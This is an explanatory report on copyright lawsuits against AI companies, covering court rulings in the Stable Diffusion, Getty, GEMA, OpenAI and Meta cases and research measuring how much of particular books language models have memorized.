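Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the amended complaint on 12 August 2024, in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*. Runway, a new defendant that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, challenged the theories that the trained model is itself an infringing copy of the artists' works and that distributing the model amounts to distributing those works. The judge noted that both theories depend on whether the model contains the works in some form. He found it plausible that it does, relying on Mostaque's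 remarks, the academic papers and the pictures that the products made in response to the artists' names.

The judge found it didn't matter at this stage that the works might exist in the model only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". He cited a copyright treatise's point that a film is still a film on videotape or disc. The artists' lawyers had similarly compared the model's file of parameters to a DVD. The analogy works well for an image that Stable Diffusion reproduces on request, but badly for the great majority of its training images, which nobody has shown how to extract.

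The same evidence supported the claim that Stability AI had induced other people to infringe. The company replied that an isolated word from its chief executive could not prove intent, and that Stable Diffusion has many lawful uses. Judge Orrick thought it plausible that the company had built the model to make infringement easier, given Mostaque's remark that it can "recreate" training images and the papers showing that it sometimes does. He left for later the dispute over whether such reproduction was a "glitch", as Stability AI said, or by design, as the artists said.

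DeviantArt, which had trained no model and only offered Stable Diffusion to its users, made the strongest scientific argument. It asked Judge Orrick to read all of the "Carlini paper" and pointed out that only 109 of the 350,000 images had produced near-copies, even though the 350,000 were the most duplicated images in the data. DeviantArt argued that this made it implausible that the model could reproduce any of the plaintiffs' works. Judge Orrick declined to dismiss the claim based on a defendant's reading of the study, because the paper was only one part of the allegations and the artists disputed what its sample and results implied.

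Judge Orrick refused a similar request from Runway, which wanted him to take judicial notice of the full contents of three academic articles that the artists had cited. Judicial notice lets a court accept something as established without further proof, so Runway could have used the articles' limitations against the artists before either side had produced any evidence. He held that it was too early to settle disputes of fact this way.

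Seven weeks earlier, Judge Tigar had used what he took to be the limits of a memorization study against the programmers in the Copilot case. The legal claims partly explain the difference. The programmers had to allege identical copies, while the artists only had to make it plausible that Stable Diffusion contains their works in some form. Nasr and colleagues had also tested Stable Diffusion itself. Even so, Judge Orrick was more careful about the stage of the case. DeviantArt's argument is good, but it concerns the weight of the evidence.

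Midjourney objected that the pictures its product made from the artists' names might resemble their work because of unregistered works or elements that copyright doesn't protect. The judge replied that the artists were using those pictures to show that their theory was plausible, not to prove infringement. He also distinguished the case from the authors' suit against Meta, where Judge Chhabria had rejected the theory that a language model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on.

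The artists lost their Section 1202(b) claim, which alleged that the training process strips out signatures, watermarks and captions. Judge Orrick dismissed it with prejudice because they had not alleged that any output was identical to a plaintiff's work. He followed Judge Tigar in requiring identicality, while acknowledging that the law was unsettled. He mentioned the researchers' near-exact copies in a note, but those were copies of other people's images, so the extraction results that had helped save the copyright claims did not help this one.

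### The English and German judgments

In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite results on whether an AI model can itself be a copy of the works it was trained on. Neither case was the firm's. On 4 November, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the English High Court held that Stable Diffusion is not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the finished model doesn't store or reproduce them. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial, for lack of evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright claim was that the company had brought an infringing article into the country. Getty didn't try to prove that the model retained its photographs, but argued that a model can be an infringing copy because of how the developer made it, even if the finished model holds no copy. The judge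 gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against OpenAI. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court held that a model that has memorized lyrics in its parameters contains a reproduction of them under German copyright law. It found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. OpenAI could appeal.

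The two results conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA could show the court that the model reproduced its members' lyrics, while Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion still contained its photographs. Neither judgment binds an American court. But if Judge Orrick reasons similarly, the artists will need to extract their own pictures from the defendants' models, and examples of other people's photographs will not be enough.

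### The evidence still to come

The Fashion Law's list of the filings, *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*, records another amended complaint from the artists on 31 October 2024. In January 2026 they asked for permission to file yet another, according to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026).

The lawsuit gives the artists a chance to examine the companies' own models and data. They wanted to show the defendants' most confidential material to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist they had picked as an expert, but a magistrate judge prohibited this in July 2025. Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California upheld that decision in *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025). The order doesn't stop the artists from using other experts.

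The court originally set the trial for 8 September 2026, according to NYU JIPEL, a law journal at New York University. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Judge Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027. On 28 September he postponed it again, over Stability AI's opposition, to 29 September 2027. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge doesn't expect to allow any more delays and has set no trial date. Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026.

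## Language models trained on books

The authors who sued OpenAI in the summer of 2023 had no extraction study of ChatGPT to cite, whereas the artists had one for the model in their suit. Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad filed first. Their complaint cites no memorization study, although Carlini and colleagues' work on language models had been public for more than a year. Their lawyers relied on ChatGPT's summaries of the two authors' novels and on clues about which books OpenAI had used for training.

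### Summaries and datasets

For an exhibit to the *Tremblay v. OpenAI complaint* (Saveri, Zirpoli, Young and colleagues, 2023), the lawyers asked ChatGPT to summarize Tremblay's horror novel *The Cabin at the End of the World* one part at a time. ChatGPT named the main characters, placed the cabin in northern New Hampshire, and described a seven-year-old girl catching grasshoppers when the first stranger arrives. The lawyers called the summaries "very accurate" and argued that ChatGPT could write them only because OpenAI had trained it on the books.

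That doesn't follow, because reviews and online discussions of a novel also describe its plot, and a model trained on a large part of the web would have learned from those too. The lawyers attributed the summaries' mistakes to the way a language model mixes material from many sources, but then some of the correct details could also have come from other sources. Even if OpenAI trained on the novel, a summary in new words shows only that the model retained the story. To show memorization, the lawyers would have needed ChatGPT to reproduce Tremblay's own sentences.

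The lawyers had better evidence about datasets. OpenAI had disclosed in 2020 that 15% of the training data for GPT-3, an earlier model, came from two collections of online books, but it had not said which books. The lawyers compared the published sizes of these collections with that of BookCorpus, an older set of about 7,000 books. One was about nine times as large and the other about 42 times as large, which would mean about 63,000 and 294,000 books. Project Gutenberg, an archive of books whose copyright has expired, had about 60,000. The lawyers argued that only shadow libraries could have supplied 294,000. The estimate assumes that the average book is about as long in all three collections, and it can't show that any particular novel was included.

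Meta had been more open about Llama, its family of language models. Llama's training data included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books copied from a shadow library, including the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs therefore didn't need summaries to show that Meta had copied their work. Meta eventually stopped disputing the copying and argued only that it was lawful.

The lawyers also used the model-as-copy theory, arguing that OpenAI's models can't function without the "expressive information" extracted from the plaintiffs' books, and that the models and all their outputs are therefore infringing derivative works. This version of the theory doesn't depend on whether a model has memorized any given book. Under it, any text ChatGPT produces would infringe the copyright in Awad's novel *Bunny*, even if the text had nothing to do with the novel.

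### The early rulings

Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the theory in the Meta case in November 2023 because he could not see how Llama recast or adapted any of the books. He dismissed every claim except direct infringement. Judge Orrick later let a similar theory go ahead in the Stable Diffusion case, where the artists had extraction results to support it.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled on both suits against OpenAI in February 2024. According to *Tremblay v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024), a summary of the decision by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, she dismissed the claim over ChatGPT's outputs because the authors hadn't identified any output that was substantially similar to their books. Like Judge Chhabria, she rejected their attempt to use an earlier music case to avoid that requirement. The claim that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying the books for training survived because OpenAI hadn't asked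 her to dismiss it.

The judge also dismissed the Section 1202(b) claims. The lawyers had alleged that training removes copyright management information (CMI) by design and that ChatGPT never reproduced any of it. But their complaint counts a book's title and its author's name as CMI, and the first ChatGPT summary in their exhibit opens with both. The judge pointed out that the summaries named the authors.

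ChatGPT's book summaries later became more useful to the plaintiffs as alleged infringements than they had been as proof of training. After the suits against OpenAI joined a merged case in New York, the plaintiffs, including Tremblay, argued that ChatGPT's outputs themselves infringe (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits*, 2025). Judge Sidney Stein let that claim go ahead in October 2025 because the examples in the complaint were similar enough to the books (Whitford, *ChatGPT book summaries pass US 'similarity' test for infringement claim*, 2025). Copyright can protect a detailed plot as well as exact wording, so the claim doesn't require extracting the books' text from the model.

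### The expert tests of Llama

The Meta case, which by then had thirteen plaintiffs, reached summary judgment in June 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Chhabria considered tests by an expert for each side. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model repeat its training data, and could not get any version of Llama to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests, but only from the version most prone to repeating its training data. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

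The judge described tokens as words and punctuation marks, and later in the opinion gave the length of the passages as 50 words. They were probably shorter, since 50 tokens came to only about 25 words in the study by Carlini and colleagues. Meta had also trained its models further to stop them repeating copyrighted text, and the judge thought this had worked. He concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the plaintiffs' books.

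The 60% figure could be more favourable to the authors than it looks. The opinion doesn't explain how their expert chose her passages, but if she chose them evenly across the books, the model had memorized a good deal of the text in short pieces. Fifty tokens is also the usual target in extraction research, so the limit may partly reflect what the experts were looking for. But her own concession about percentages made it hard for the authors to argue these points.

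### How the tests affected fair use

Meta's defence was fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. Judge Chhabria relied on the memorization tests when weighing three of them.

On the purpose of Meta's use, the authors argued that because Llama can imitate their styles, it repackages their books. Judge Chhabria replied that copyright doesn't protect style, and that a model that produces no more than 50 words of a book isn't repackaging it. Meta had copied whole books, but he thought this mattered little because users could not get a meaningful amount of the text back out. He also accepted that a whole book is more useful for training than part of one.

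The test results weakened the authors' case most on market harm, the factor the judge considered most important. One of their theories was that Llama could reproduce text from their books. The judge compared Llama with Google Books, a search service that let users see scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book. An appeals court had found no significant harm to authors even from that much text. He added that a coherent block of 16% would raise a very different question, and that a short passage can matter if it is the heart of a book. He rejected the authors' other main theory, that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, as circular, because a copyright owner in any fair use case could claim to have lost the fee for the disputed use.

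The judge thought the plaintiffs might have won by arguing "market dilution", which doesn't depend on memorization. A model could take sales from the books it learned from by flooding the market with new romance novels or biographies, even if it never repeated a line of an existing one. The plaintiffs had barely raised this argument, and they offered no evidence that dilution affected their own books. He granted Meta summary judgment on the training claim, but wrote that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments" and that the ruling bound only the thirteen of them.

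The fair use finding also ended a CMI claim that the plaintiffs had added later. Two days after the main ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) held that a company can't intend to assist an infringement if it correctly believes the copying is fair use. The claim therefore failed without any dispute over whether Llama's output was identical to the books.

### What remains of the Meta case

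The remaining claims concern how Meta obtained the books. It used torrenting, a form of file-sharing in which a computer may upload pieces of a file to others while downloading the rest. The authors say that Meta distributed their books this way. In March 2026 Judge Chhabria reluctantly let them add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026).

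On 8 June 2026 the authors asked Judge Chhabria to let them appeal part of his 2025 ruling immediately. *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported that the request covered only the downloading of books from shadow libraries, and that they reserved the right to appeal on market dilution later. Neither issue depends on the tests of Llama.

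Judge Chhabria denied the motion to seek an interlocutory appeal. In his order, which appears in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026), he called the issue "a difficult one" and accepted that Judge William Alsup, who had treated downloading separately from training in a case against Anthropic, "makes a good point". But Chhabria expected a final judgment in at least one of the Meta cases before long, and wanted the appeals court to consider all the issues together. He will hear summary judgment motions on the torrenting claims on 25 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026).

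### How much models memorize of particular books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization of individual books. Most extraction studies report an average for a whole training set, which doesn't show an author how much of one novel was memorized. They tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 models that anyone can download. They picked half the books at random, and the other half included popular titles, obscure ones and works by the plaintiffs in the Meta case.

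The team moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step it took 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. That probability is the product of the individual token probabilities, *p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀, so it is tiny unless almost every token is highly probable. Even if each token has a probability of 90%, the probability of all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, and reported the share of the book's characters that fell within such passages.

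At the 0.1% threshold, a user might need a thousand attempts to get the passage. To check whether the threshold was too low, the researchers ran the test on a novel published after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage scored below a trillionth of the threshold. A model is therefore very unlikely to reach the threshold on a passage it hasn't memorized.

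Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. But it had memorized 96.3% of the first Harry Potter novel, almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. It generated a near-verbatim copy of the whole Harry Potter novel from the book's first few words. In January 2026 a group that included Cooper reported recovering nearly all of the novel from one commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only about 4% from another, GPT-4.1.

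The models had memorized very little of most of the plaintiffs' books. For Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, the share was below 0.4% in every model, and the team extracted almost nothing from David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly*. The exception was Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of it, although the team could not extract some sections even with 800-token prompts. Short prompts can underestimate memorization. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, longer prompts raised the share from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

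The results for Kadrey and Hwang fit the expert evidence in court, but the result for Coates, also a plaintiff, is harder to reconcile with it. The Coates result is consistent with the 50-token limit, because Cooper and colleagues also looked for 50 tokens at a time, and a model can have memorized most of a book in pieces of that length. But most of a book is surely a "significant percentage". The experts may have tested other versions of Llama, or versions with Meta's extra training against repetition. Even with the Coates result in evidence, the plaintiffs would have struggled to show that Llama replaces the book, because a reader would need to own half of it to extract the other half this way.

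Two of the researchers had ties to companies that the firm has sued. The Kadrey opinion lists Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, among Meta's lawyers, and Cooper worked for Microsoft until December 2025. The researchers nonetheless argue that Llama 3.1 70B may be a derivative work of the books it has largely memorized. This is a much narrower version of the theory that Judge Chhabria rejected. If a court agreed and found no fair use, each download of the model could count as distributing a copy of those books.

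### Why uneven memorization matters for class actions

In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, but a court must first certify that their claims raise common questions. The *Tremblay v. OpenAI* complaint proposed a class of everyone who owns the US copyright in a work that OpenAI used for training. The questions it listed as common to the class included whether ChatGPT itself is a derivative of the plaintiffs' books and whether its outputs are.

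Cooper and colleagues' findings suggest that neither question has a single answer. A model might be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*, and a smaller model from the same company might be a copy of neither. Memorization varied even among Coates's books. The researchers argue that a court would need test results for every book, and that courts generally refuse to certify a class in such circumstances.

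The team's 3,000 or so tests took 394 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or about three hours each. At that rate, testing every book in Books3 on one model would take about 72 years on one processor, but less than a month on a thousand. The main obstacle is probably not computing time but that the results would divide the authors into those with a claim and those without. A court might accept a smaller class limited to heavily memorized books, but it would exclude most of the authors who brought the Meta case.

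Claims about copying books for training largely avoid this problem, because a company that copied the Books3 collection copied every book in it. The single claim of direct infringement in the firm's later complaints against NVIDIA, Apple and Salesforce has the same advantage. In the Meta case, class certification was still undecided in June 2026, according to *Kadrey v. Meta Joint Case Management* (2026), a court filing. The torrenting claims don't depend on memorization either, but they may raise a different question that has to be answered book by book. Meta argues that even if it uploaded some of the files it was downloading, that doesn't prove it uploaded any of the plaintiffs' books.
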